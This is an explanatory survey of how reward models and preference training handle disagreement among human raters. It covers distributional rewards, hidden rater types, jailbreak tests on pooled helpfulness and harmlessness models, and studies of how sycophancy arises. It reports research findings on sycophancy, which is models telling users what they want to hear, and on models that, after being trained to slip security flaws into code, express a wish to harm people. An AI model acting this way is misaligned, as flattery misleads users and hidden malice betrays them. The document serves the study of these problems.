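A policy trained against a reward model learns about the raters only through the scores, so training can't pass on their disagreement this way unless the scores reflect it. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can reflect disagreement only in the gap between two answers' scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking that gap.

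### What the gap should record

In theory, the gap between two responses' scores is a good record of how raters divided over them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula brings the predicted win rates as close as possible to the actual ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce all the win rates, the fit will find it given enough data. A pair that divides raters 55–45 then has a gap of 0.2, and a pair that divides them 99–1 has a gap of 4.6.

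This works only if developers train on individual votes, because a majority label is the same for a 3–1 vote as for a 4–0 vote. Even with every vote, one set of scores may not fit all the pairs. Suppose 99.8% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 63% prefer A to a third answer, D, and 63% prefer D to B. The score gaps between A and D and between D and B should then each be about 0.5, which puts A about 1 above B. But the 99.8% preference for A over B requires a gap of about 6.

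If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit predicts that A beats B 89% of the time and beats D 74% of the time. It is underconfident about the pair on which raters agree and overconfident about the pair that divides them.

### Tests on agreed and divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who had obtained the individual raters' judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tested whether real reward models keep a record of disagreement. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority's label for each pair of answers and others on every rater's label. They then scored new pairs and used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap between the two scores into a probability that the higher-scoring answer would be preferred, which is 50% when the scores are equal.

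| New pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly diverging | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The first row covers pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. The last row covers a subset of the diverging pairs, where some raters thought one answer was significantly better and others thought the other was.

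The reward models were about as confident on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, so a divided vote can be no more lopsided than 3–1, or 75%. On those pairs, the model trained on majority labels still gave its higher-scored answer an average probability of 79.8%. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for divided pairs, by three or four percentage points.

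Training on all the labels lowered the MultiPref model's average confidence by about 12 points on agreed preferences and 13 on diverging pairs, which left the two averages less than a point apart. The scores therefore reflected that the dataset contained disagreement, but barely showed which pairs raters disagreed on.

The gaps were smaller when most raters had called the answers a tie, so the models had learned something about when two answers are equally good. The gaps did not shrink in the same way when raters were divided, either for these models or for reward models trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores directly. With aggregated scores, the average gap was 0.81 points on agreed preferences, 0.71 on diverging pairs and 0.83 on strongly diverging ones.

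These results don't contradict the theory, which assumes unlimited data. A real reward model scores a new pair from its text, using what it learned from other pairs. Length was the most common source of disagreement in these datasets. If most raters lean toward longer answers, an obvious difference in length could produce a large score gap on the very pairs that raters disagree about. That would also explain why the strongly diverging pairs had larger gaps than diverging pairs in general, though these groups were small (74 pairs in MultiPref and 69 in HelpSteer2) and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

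*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from a larger set of judgments. Twenty-five people judged each example, and all the examples were answers to open-ended requests. Reward models, language models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when the answers were of similar quality overall.

Replacing the reward model with an AI judge doesn't preserve the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues allowed a judge to declare ties, but it picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

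### Giving each answer a spread of scores

A distributional reward model has somewhere else to record disagreement. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, the network reads a prompt and an answer and produces two numbers. One is the answer's mean value, μ, and the other is a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely its value varies with the hidden context. To predict a comparison, we imagine drawing a value for each answer from a bell curve with that mean and width. The probability that *a* has the higher value is

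$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. The loss for a comparison that *a* won is −ln *P*(*a* ≻ *b*), so training adjusts both numbers to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A second version, called categorical, replaces the bell curve with a separate probability for each of several evenly spaced values. It can therefore represent an answer that some raters value highly and the rest value very little, with nobody in between.

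Suppose *a*'s mean is one point higher than *b*'s. The formula predicts that *a* wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% of the time if both are 2. If 64% of raters prefer *a*, the average loss is 0.97 with the narrow curves and 0.65 with the wide ones, so training favors the wide ones. But narrow curves with means a quarter of a point apart would fit this pair equally well.

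Other pairs can help settle the matter. No set of single scores could fit the three win rates among A, B and D, but the formula gives them almost exactly if A, D and B have means of 1, 0 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, 3 and 0.5. The wide spread belongs to D, the answer that divides people. With only three answers, other combinations of means and standard deviations would fit too.

The spread reflects disagreement rather than a lack of data. More votes make the estimate of the split more precise, but they don't make the raters agree. With 100 votes on a pair, the estimated share for one answer has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 votes, up to half a point. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that even with unlimited data, their method need not settle on a single value for an answer. In their experiment with numbers from 0 to 1, it correctly gave a wide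 spread to numbers above 0.8, whose value depended on a hidden variable, and a narrow spread to the rest.

They summarize the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with a measure called *r*²:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\mu(a)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big[\mu(a)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(a)^2\big]}$$

*r*² is the share of the variance in value that the visible text explains. It equals the variance of the mean value across answers divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. If the means have a variance of 4 and the average variance within answers is 1, *r*² is 0.8. If disagreement raises the average variance within answers to 4, *r*² falls to 0.5.

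Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predictions unchanged. A standard deviation of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the model's other means and standard deviations. The *r*² measure is unaffected because it is a ratio.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, showing whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing a threshold at −1 and a 16% chance of passing one at 1, its quality score must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. With chances of 69% and 31%, the standard deviation would be about 2. They report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with divided votes. But their threshold labels came from other reward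 models and AI judges, which gave each answer one quality score. Such labels don't show whether people disagree about the answer, so that information must still come from the raters' split votes.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training in another way, by using how strongly raters preferred an answer. In their model, raters call a pair a tie if the answers differ in value by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference above 1.5. This helps distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who are divided. Suppose the average difference is zero, so each answer wins half the time. If the difference varies across raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of them should call the pair a tie and almost none should report a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 3, 13% should call it a tie and 62% should report a significant preference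 for one answer or the other.

They measured how well each reward model detected strongly diverging pairs using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of disagreement, and all of these models did slightly worse than guessing, with AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.49. The distributional models scored about 0.16 higher. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.46 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels to 0.62 for a model that predicted a mean and variance. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65. The distributional models also predicted raters' choices about as well as the single-score ones.

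A score of 0.65 means the model still misorders about a third of such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues' original training method did worse in this test, at 0.55 and 0.57. It also predicted raters' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with about 65% to 68% for single-score models. Real disagreement is evidently harder to learn than the sharp change at 0.8 in the number experiment.

### Identifying hidden types of rater

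A spread shows that people differ over an answer, but not which of them would agree with each other about the next one. To predict that, developers need to identify the types of rater behind the labels. Anonymous comparisons often don't contain this information, no matter how the reward model represents disagreement.

An even split in anonymous votes can come from random choices or from two firmly opposed groups. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that everyone wanted to decline the choice but was forced to make one. Developers should filter out the noise if the choices were random and personalize the model if the split is firm, while a widespread wish to decline suggests that the model should ask what the user wants.

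Letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference to report. Asking the same rater twice reveals lasting disagreement, which Saravanan and colleagues measure by τ, the variance between raters in their average choice when the two answers count as +1 and −1. They derive a simple identity:

$$P(\text{two raters disagree})-P(\text{one rater disagrees with himself or herself})=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

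When raters are evenly divided on a pair, any two of them disagree half the time. If each rater also reversed 32% of their own choices, as people did in the study that repeated comparisons after three days, τ would be 0.36. It would be 1 if nobody reversed a choice and 0 if everyone chose at random. In simulations built to match the theory, the right one of the three responses could be reliably identified only when the data included both repeats and abstentions.

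*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives a short proof that even comparisons of many different pairs may not reveal the hidden types if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and half the raters have exactly the opposite weights to the other half. If the first half choose one answer with probability σ(*d*), where σ is again the logistic function, the second half choose it with probability σ(−*d*). These two probabilities add up to one, so every pair in the dataset comes out 50–50, as it would if every rater were indifferent between the answers.

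Asking raters to choose among three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose one group values a frank reply at 2, a neutral one at 0 and a flattering one at −2, while an equally large group values them in reverse. Raters as a whole split evenly between any two of these replies. But when shown all three, they choose the frank and flattering replies about 44% of the time each and the neutral one about 12%. Indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice from each of a very large number of raters can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the answers vary enough in their features, and that what raters see doesn't depend on their type.

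The paper also makes the broader claim that no finite number of two-answer comparisons per rater is enough, but its proof covers only one comparison per rater. In the example, having each rater choose between the frank and neutral replies twice would reveal the opposed groups, because their members would make the same choice both times 79% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent raters. This agrees with results cited by Halpern and colleagues, in which two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types in a population. Working out one person's weights takes far more comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of varied comparisons has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward, so a reward with 4,000 features would need at least 4,000 comparisons from each person.

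They tested the idea with simulated raters, who each had one of three personalities and chose phrases that suited it. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, each shared by 30% of the raters, and the remaining 40% had the third. Each rater made one choice. Ordinary DPO predicted the opposed groups' choices 53% and 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the third group's choices 67% of the time. The opposed groups had largely canceled each other out, so the third group determined what the model learned, although it was a minority.

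Chidambaram and colleagues then used a method that alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a separate language model for each type. When raters chose between two phrases, its accuracy was 52% and 55% for the opposed groups. When they chose among three, it rose to 58% for both, still well below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained with the true types and much more data.

A single reward model may lose less accuracy when raters disagree less sharply. In another simulation, based on polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each rater answered 32 questions, and the method sorted the raters into types. Training a separate model for each type changed accuracy by no more than three points in any country and slightly lowered it in two, so using one model for all raters had lost little accuracy.

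Other methods also learn several rewards instead of one. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes a method that searches for a set of reward functions serving different groups, without using group membership labels. But if each rater made only one anonymous comparison, the same set of rewards could fit a divided population or an indifferent one, and no method could determine from those data whether the groups were real.

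### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so the hidden context is known and researchers can check what pooling the labels does. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part of the dataset and a third on both parts together, without indicating which instruction lay behind each label.

They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot help with something harmful. Each prompt came with a safe answer and an unsafe one, and the researchers counted how often the models scored the unsafe one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

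| Reward model | Labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

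The distributional models detected the missing instruction, with their lowest *r*² on the pooled data. The model that gives each answer a mean and variance had an *r*² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the pooled data. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A value of 0.53 can therefore indicate pooled instructions in one model and a single instruction in the other, so a developer would need a comparable dataset to interpret it.

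The rows marked "low quantile" show results for a more cautious score that takes the spread into account. Each answer is scored by the value its reward falls below in only 1% of hidden contexts, rather than by its mean. For a bell curve, this is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose an unsafe answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but harmful, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but its low quantile is about −2.7, compared with about −0.2 for the refusal. In the experiment, this change cut the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its agreement with raters on helpfulness. The new rate is lower than the ordinary pooled model's 25.1% but higher than the 3.7% of the model trained only on harmlessness.

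Scoring by a low quantile makes a model cautious but not necessarily fair to minorities, because it penalizes any answer that some people dislike, however much others need it. In the Pell Grant example, the 1% quantile is −0.1 for including the paragraph, which reflects the small loss to well-off students, and 0 for leaving it out. Scoring by that quantile would therefore drop the paragraph, despite its large benefit to poorer students.

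The pooled single-score model ranked the unsafe answer first on about a quarter of the prompts, near the 28% midpoint between the rates for the helpful and harmless models. On each prompt it put one answer above the other, so its scores give a single ordering, intermediate between those of the other two models, rather than two opposing pulls. A network could produce this ordering by computing helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adding them, or by learning a single blended standard. The experiment measured only the scores, so it can't show which happened. If the network did add two separate quantities, it would resemble the self-driving car's planner, which has a fixed tradeoff between comfort and speed and no internal conflict.

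The distributional models come closer to representing two sides, since a wide spread can show that an answer is good by one standard and bad by another. But the spread describes the raters' disagreement and doesn't by itself push toward either answer. To train a policy in the usual way, developers also have to reduce each distribution to one number, such as its mean or a low quantile. This can turn the disagreement into a penalty on divisive answers, which would teach the policy to avoid them but not what each side wanted.

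Pooling blended the two standards unevenly. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model's agreement with raters about helpfulness was only about four points lower than that of the model trained on helpfulness alone. On jailbreaks, it preferred the unsafe answer less than half as often as the helpfulness-only model did. The labels didn't record which instruction the raters had followed, but the prompts gave some indication, because harmful requests read differently from ordinary ones.

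## Switching between dispositions as the context changes

A reward model scores answers to a particular prompt, so it can match one group of raters' preferences on some prompts and another group's on others. This happens only if something in the prompt predicts which group judged the answers. Because preference training exaggerates small majorities, even a weak clue can make the trained model switch almost completely from one group's preferences to the other's.

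### How a weak cue produces a near-certain switch

Suppose groups A and B disagree about whether answer *y* is better than *y*′. Let *q*(*x*) be group A's share of the raters who judged prompts like *x*. The share of comparisons that *y* wins is then

$$p(x)=q(x)\,p_A+\big(1-q(x)\big)\,p_B$$

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the chances that a member of each group picks *y*. If members of A always pick *y* and members of B never do, *p*(*x*) is simply *q*(*x*).

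Suppose raters compare replies to prompts they wrote themselves, in which a poet asks whether to send off a poem. Half of the raters always prefer the frank reply, and the other half always prefer the encouraging one. Half of the prompts mention an earlier publication, and raters who prefer frankness wrote 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Each reply wins half the comparisons overall, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score the two equally. A reward model that uses the prompt can learn to score the frank reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, when the poet mentions a publication, and lower by the same amount otherwise.

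If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the favored reply by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference policy gave both replies equally often, the trained model gives the frank reply about 98% of the time when the prompt mentions a publication and about 2% of the time when it doesn't.

This switch is much sharper than the cue that triggers it. If users resemble the raters, about 60% of them get the reply they want, up from 50% without the cue, while the other 40% almost always get the reply they don't want. Careless raters weaken the effect only a little. If raters followed their own group's preference 80% of the time, the favored reply would win 56% of the comparisons, and the trained model would still give it about 92% of the time.

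A model can learn to switch dispositions in this way only if the cue helps predict which rater is judging. A cue such as a poet's publications can't do so if developers assign prompts to raters at random.

A model could also come to switch dispositions in two ways that don't require raters to disagree. Raters may judge answers on behalf of the person who wrote the prompt, so that the same rater rewards a conservative answer for a conservative user and a liberal answer for a liberal one. Or the model may already have adapted its answers to users before preference training, and evenly split raters would not change that.

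### Agreement with users in preference data

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is the best-studied behavior that could come from this kind of switching. A sycophantic model gives opposite answers to people with opposite views. If raters tend to reward answers that match their own opinions, and their prompts reveal those opinions, training could produce sycophancy the same way it produced frankness toward published poets.

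Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for a preference of this kind in three sets of human comparisons. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used an AI grader to score how far each response validated what the user had said. The gap in the table below is the chance that the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the chance that it was less agreeable.

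| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Besides Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the study used Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study differences in values.

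These gaps are small, but training can enlarge small preferences. Leaving ties aside, raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, an initially neutral model trained with β = 0.1 would give the more agreeable one about 97% of the time. For Community Alignment, the figure would be about 73%. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so these figures show how strong the amplification can be rather than what a real model would do.

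Agreement is also often correct. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favored the more agreeable response by about 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, and rewarding agreement there is harmless. The datasets differed when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships. Raters still favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they slightly favored the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' instructions matter. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the request themselves, which encourages judging on the user's behalf.

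A dataset would show the same gap if every rater slightly preferred agreement, or if raters with opposed opinions each rewarded their own side. The analysis didn't sort raters by their views, so it can't distinguish these cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but didn't train a model on them.

Whether a bias in the labels grows depends on the answers that the model itself tends to give. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes a formal result about this. Let *a*(*y*) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. As training starts to move the policy away from the reference policy, the rate of endorsement changes according to

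$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[a]}{d(1/\beta)}\bigg|_{1/\beta=0}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(a,r)$$

The covariance is positive if the reference policy's answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than its other answers. Raters' preference for agreement when comparing other models' answers may not carry over to this policy's answers. Much of the evidence that preference training increases sycophancy is observational, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that this evidence often leaves unclear whether the learned reward or the optimization is responsible.

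Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran one controlled training experiment, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they had a language model write one grading guide that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. The guide that emphasized social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each guide.

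After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. This gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points, and it was positive for all 20 values. Training can therefore pass a judge's preference for agreement on to the model. But the researchers had picked the values for this purpose, and 20 randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

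### How models respond to cues about the user

Trained models change their answers when they are given a description of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional person and designed to draw inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

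A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the matching profile's effect depended on its content. That effect fell to 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. The models also responded to cues within the message. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

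Real conversations provide subtler cues. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students to use a chatbot for two weeks, which produced about 90 queries per person. The students then rated political explanations that two models had written with and without access to these conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred students' politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The explanations moved toward a student's perspective only when the model could infer that student's politics accurately, as one would expect if the switch depends on a cue about the user's group.

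General agreeableness followed a different pattern. When giving personal advice, Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the preceding conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user. Some sycophancy therefore doesn't depend on information about which view to favor.

Wording can serve as a cue too. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched political questions that used different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of the pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. When they gave models short biographies of the user, the user's stated political ideology had by far the largest effect. Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, while race, gender, age and education mattered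 little.

Telling a model one's political identity and telling it one's opinion have separate effects. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked for commentary. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine American political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others contained a first-person opinion but no information about the user's identity. AI judges rated each commentary on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

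All 13 models shifted toward the stance they associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5's commentaries for right-leaning and left-leaning identities differed by up to 15.8 points. But when given only an opinion, it shifted 5.2 points in the opposite direction, leaning left for right-leaning opinions and right for left-leaning ones. Llama 3.3 70B responded more to opinion than to identity, with gaps of 10.3 and 4.6 points. Across the models, the rank correlation between sensitivity to identity and sensitivity to opinion was −0.76.

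That correlation counts somewhat against the simplest version of the cue mechanism, in which a model uses every clue to estimate the user's group and then follows that group. We would expect such a model to be sensitive to other political signals if it is sensitive to one clear one. The exact correlation is uncertain with 13 models, but the sharp contrast between Kimi and Llama suggests that they learned to respond to particular kinds of cue.

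The combined effects fit the mechanism better. When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the shift was well below the sum of the two separate shifts, and usually close to the larger one. In the idealized example, one cue that is right 60% of the time raises the favored reply from 50% to 98%, so a second independent cue in the same direction can add less than two points. But any behavior with an upper limit would show a similar pattern, so this is weak evidence about where the switching came from.

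The instructions may also have encouraged some of the tailoring. The prompts that gave an identity told the model it was "providing an analysis for a user" with a certain background, which a model could reasonably take as a request to write for that reader. These experiments show context-switching in finished models, but they don't show that it comes from raters. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say their study can't identify which stage of training is responsible.

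### Which stage of training produces agreement

If disagreement among raters were the main source of sycophancy, sycophancy should appear or grow sharply during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three model families whose developers released a copy from each training stage. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The table shows how often the model chose the user's position.

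| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with them about half the time. All three models agreed well above that rate before preference training. Across three benchmarks and three model families, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

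This is strong evidence that sycophancy usually doesn't begin in preference training, at least in these models. But preference training may still contribute, since sycophancy in Tülu 3 rose 7 points at that stage. Yang and colleagues also didn't vary the composition of the raters, so their results don't show what a dataset with opposed groups and informative prompts would add.

Different forms of sycophancy may have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one without the claim, and how much the claim reduced that lead. A model that starts with a lead of 3 and loses 2 keeps its answer, while one that starts with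 a lead of 1 and loses 2 changes it. Counting only changed answers would make the first model look less influenced, although the claim affected both equally.

By this measure, every pre-trained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and was influenced more by a professor's claim than by one from an unreliable source. But when the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned them more often. Some of these later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, so training on comparisons between answers isn't necessary for this behavior either.

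The two studies seem to disagree on this point, because Yang and colleagues found that pre-trained models abandoned correct answers more often than the models later trained from them. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate objections, including arguments and citations, and judged free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason and read the answers from the model's probabilities. A model that is easily persuaded by a citation can still ignore an objection that gives no reason.

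### Characters learned in pre-training

A pre-trained model might side with the user because it has learned what kinds of people talk to one another. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out a general theory of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). During pre-training, a model learns to portray many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it or appear in it. Later training refines one of these, the helpful Assistant. On this theory, a training example shifts the model's idea of the Assistant toward the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

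Marks and colleagues' main evidence is that the effects of narrow training can spread beyond the trained task. Models trained to slip security flaws into code can start to express a wish to harm people, as though they had inferred that the code's author was malicious. This doesn't happen if the user in the same training data openly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. Internal patterns that are active when a model processes text about sycophantic or sarcastic people can also produce those traits in the Assistant.

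The theory suggests that when raters disagree, the model's frank and flattering dispositions come from characters in its pre-training data, and the raters' choices affect which character appears. If training rewards the model for being frank with some poets and gentle with others, the simplest character that fits may be a single tactful editor who adapts to each poet. The model's behavior would then change with the context even though it had only one disposition.

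Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that such traits form early. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it displays a trait and when it displays the opposite. They extracted vectors for four traits, including sycophancy, from copies of Olmo 3 saved at successive points in training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and adding them to the finished model's activity still changed its behavior.

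The vectors for evil and sycophancy had less effect after preference training, whereas one would expect more if that stage installed sycophancy. But the experiment measured how the model responds when researchers add a vector, which can differ from how often it flatters users unprompted.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Marks and colleagues describe a "router" view, in which later training teaches the model a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. For example, training that rewards engaging users could produce a model that selects whichever character each user likes, even if none of the characters has the goal of engaging users. Similarly, the model could learn a frank character and a flattering one in pre-training, then learn from raters' choices which cues should prompt each character.

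An experiment could separate the contributions of pre-training and the raters by using a cue with no meaning in ordinary text. Suppose every prompt carries a ticket number, and frank raters judge most of the even-numbered prompts while encouraging raters judge most of the odd-numbered ones. No character in the pre-training data is frank because of an even ticket number, so a model that switched dispositions based on the number would have learned to do so from the raters. As a control, researchers could train a second copy on the same comparisons with the ticket numbers shuffled.

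The persona explanation makes a different prediction, which concerns cues absent from the raters' data. If the frank raters' prompts mentioned only publications, a model that had learned to portray an editor among professionals might also become frank with users who mention a literary agent or an advance. It might adopt other habits of that character, such as a drier tone. But a reward model is usually built from a pre-trained language model, so it can also generalize from publications to agents. The best evidence for the persona explanation would therefore be changes in habits that the rewards did not favor.

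### One preference direction in several characters

A model that can portray characters with opposed preferences might have separate machinery for each character or share some of it among them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, using two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly had a model choose between two tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and calculated from its choices how much it valued each task. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity, to predict these values. They call the probe's weights a preference vector.

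When the models were not told to play a character, the probe predicted the values of new tasks well, with a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

The researchers then had Gemma play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and "Damien Kross", who enjoys cruelty. Kross tended slightly to value tasks the Assistant disliked, with a correlation of −0.146 between their values. When the researchers applied the probe unchanged to Gemma's activity while it played Kross, the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with Kross's values. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's tastes, that correlation should have been about −0.146.

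That correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in what Kross valued. The results across all seven characters are more convincing. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each character and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the other character's values better than the similarity between the two characters could explain.

A further test compared harmful responses with harmless ones on the same topics. Under the Assistant, the probe scored harmful responses 4.5 points lower than harmless ones. Under Kross, it scored them 1.2 points higher. A probe fitted to a separate model that represents only the content of text didn't show this reversal. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the response. When they read it at the end of the user's request in Gemma, or at either point in Qwen,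 the difference shrank but didn't reverse.

The vector also affected which tasks Gemma chose. Adding it to the model's activity over the words of one task and subtracting it over the words of the other could move the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the six characters. This could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that the vector just makes the model follow its character description more closely. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector made Kross more evil and the contrarian more contrarian.

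This suggests that Gemma's characters share some machinery for representing how good an option is, while the current character determines which options count as good. This is roughly like a thermostat, whose circuit works the same way whether a household wants 17 degrees or 23. The sharing is only partial, because each probe's predictions also leaned toward the preferences of the character it was trained on.

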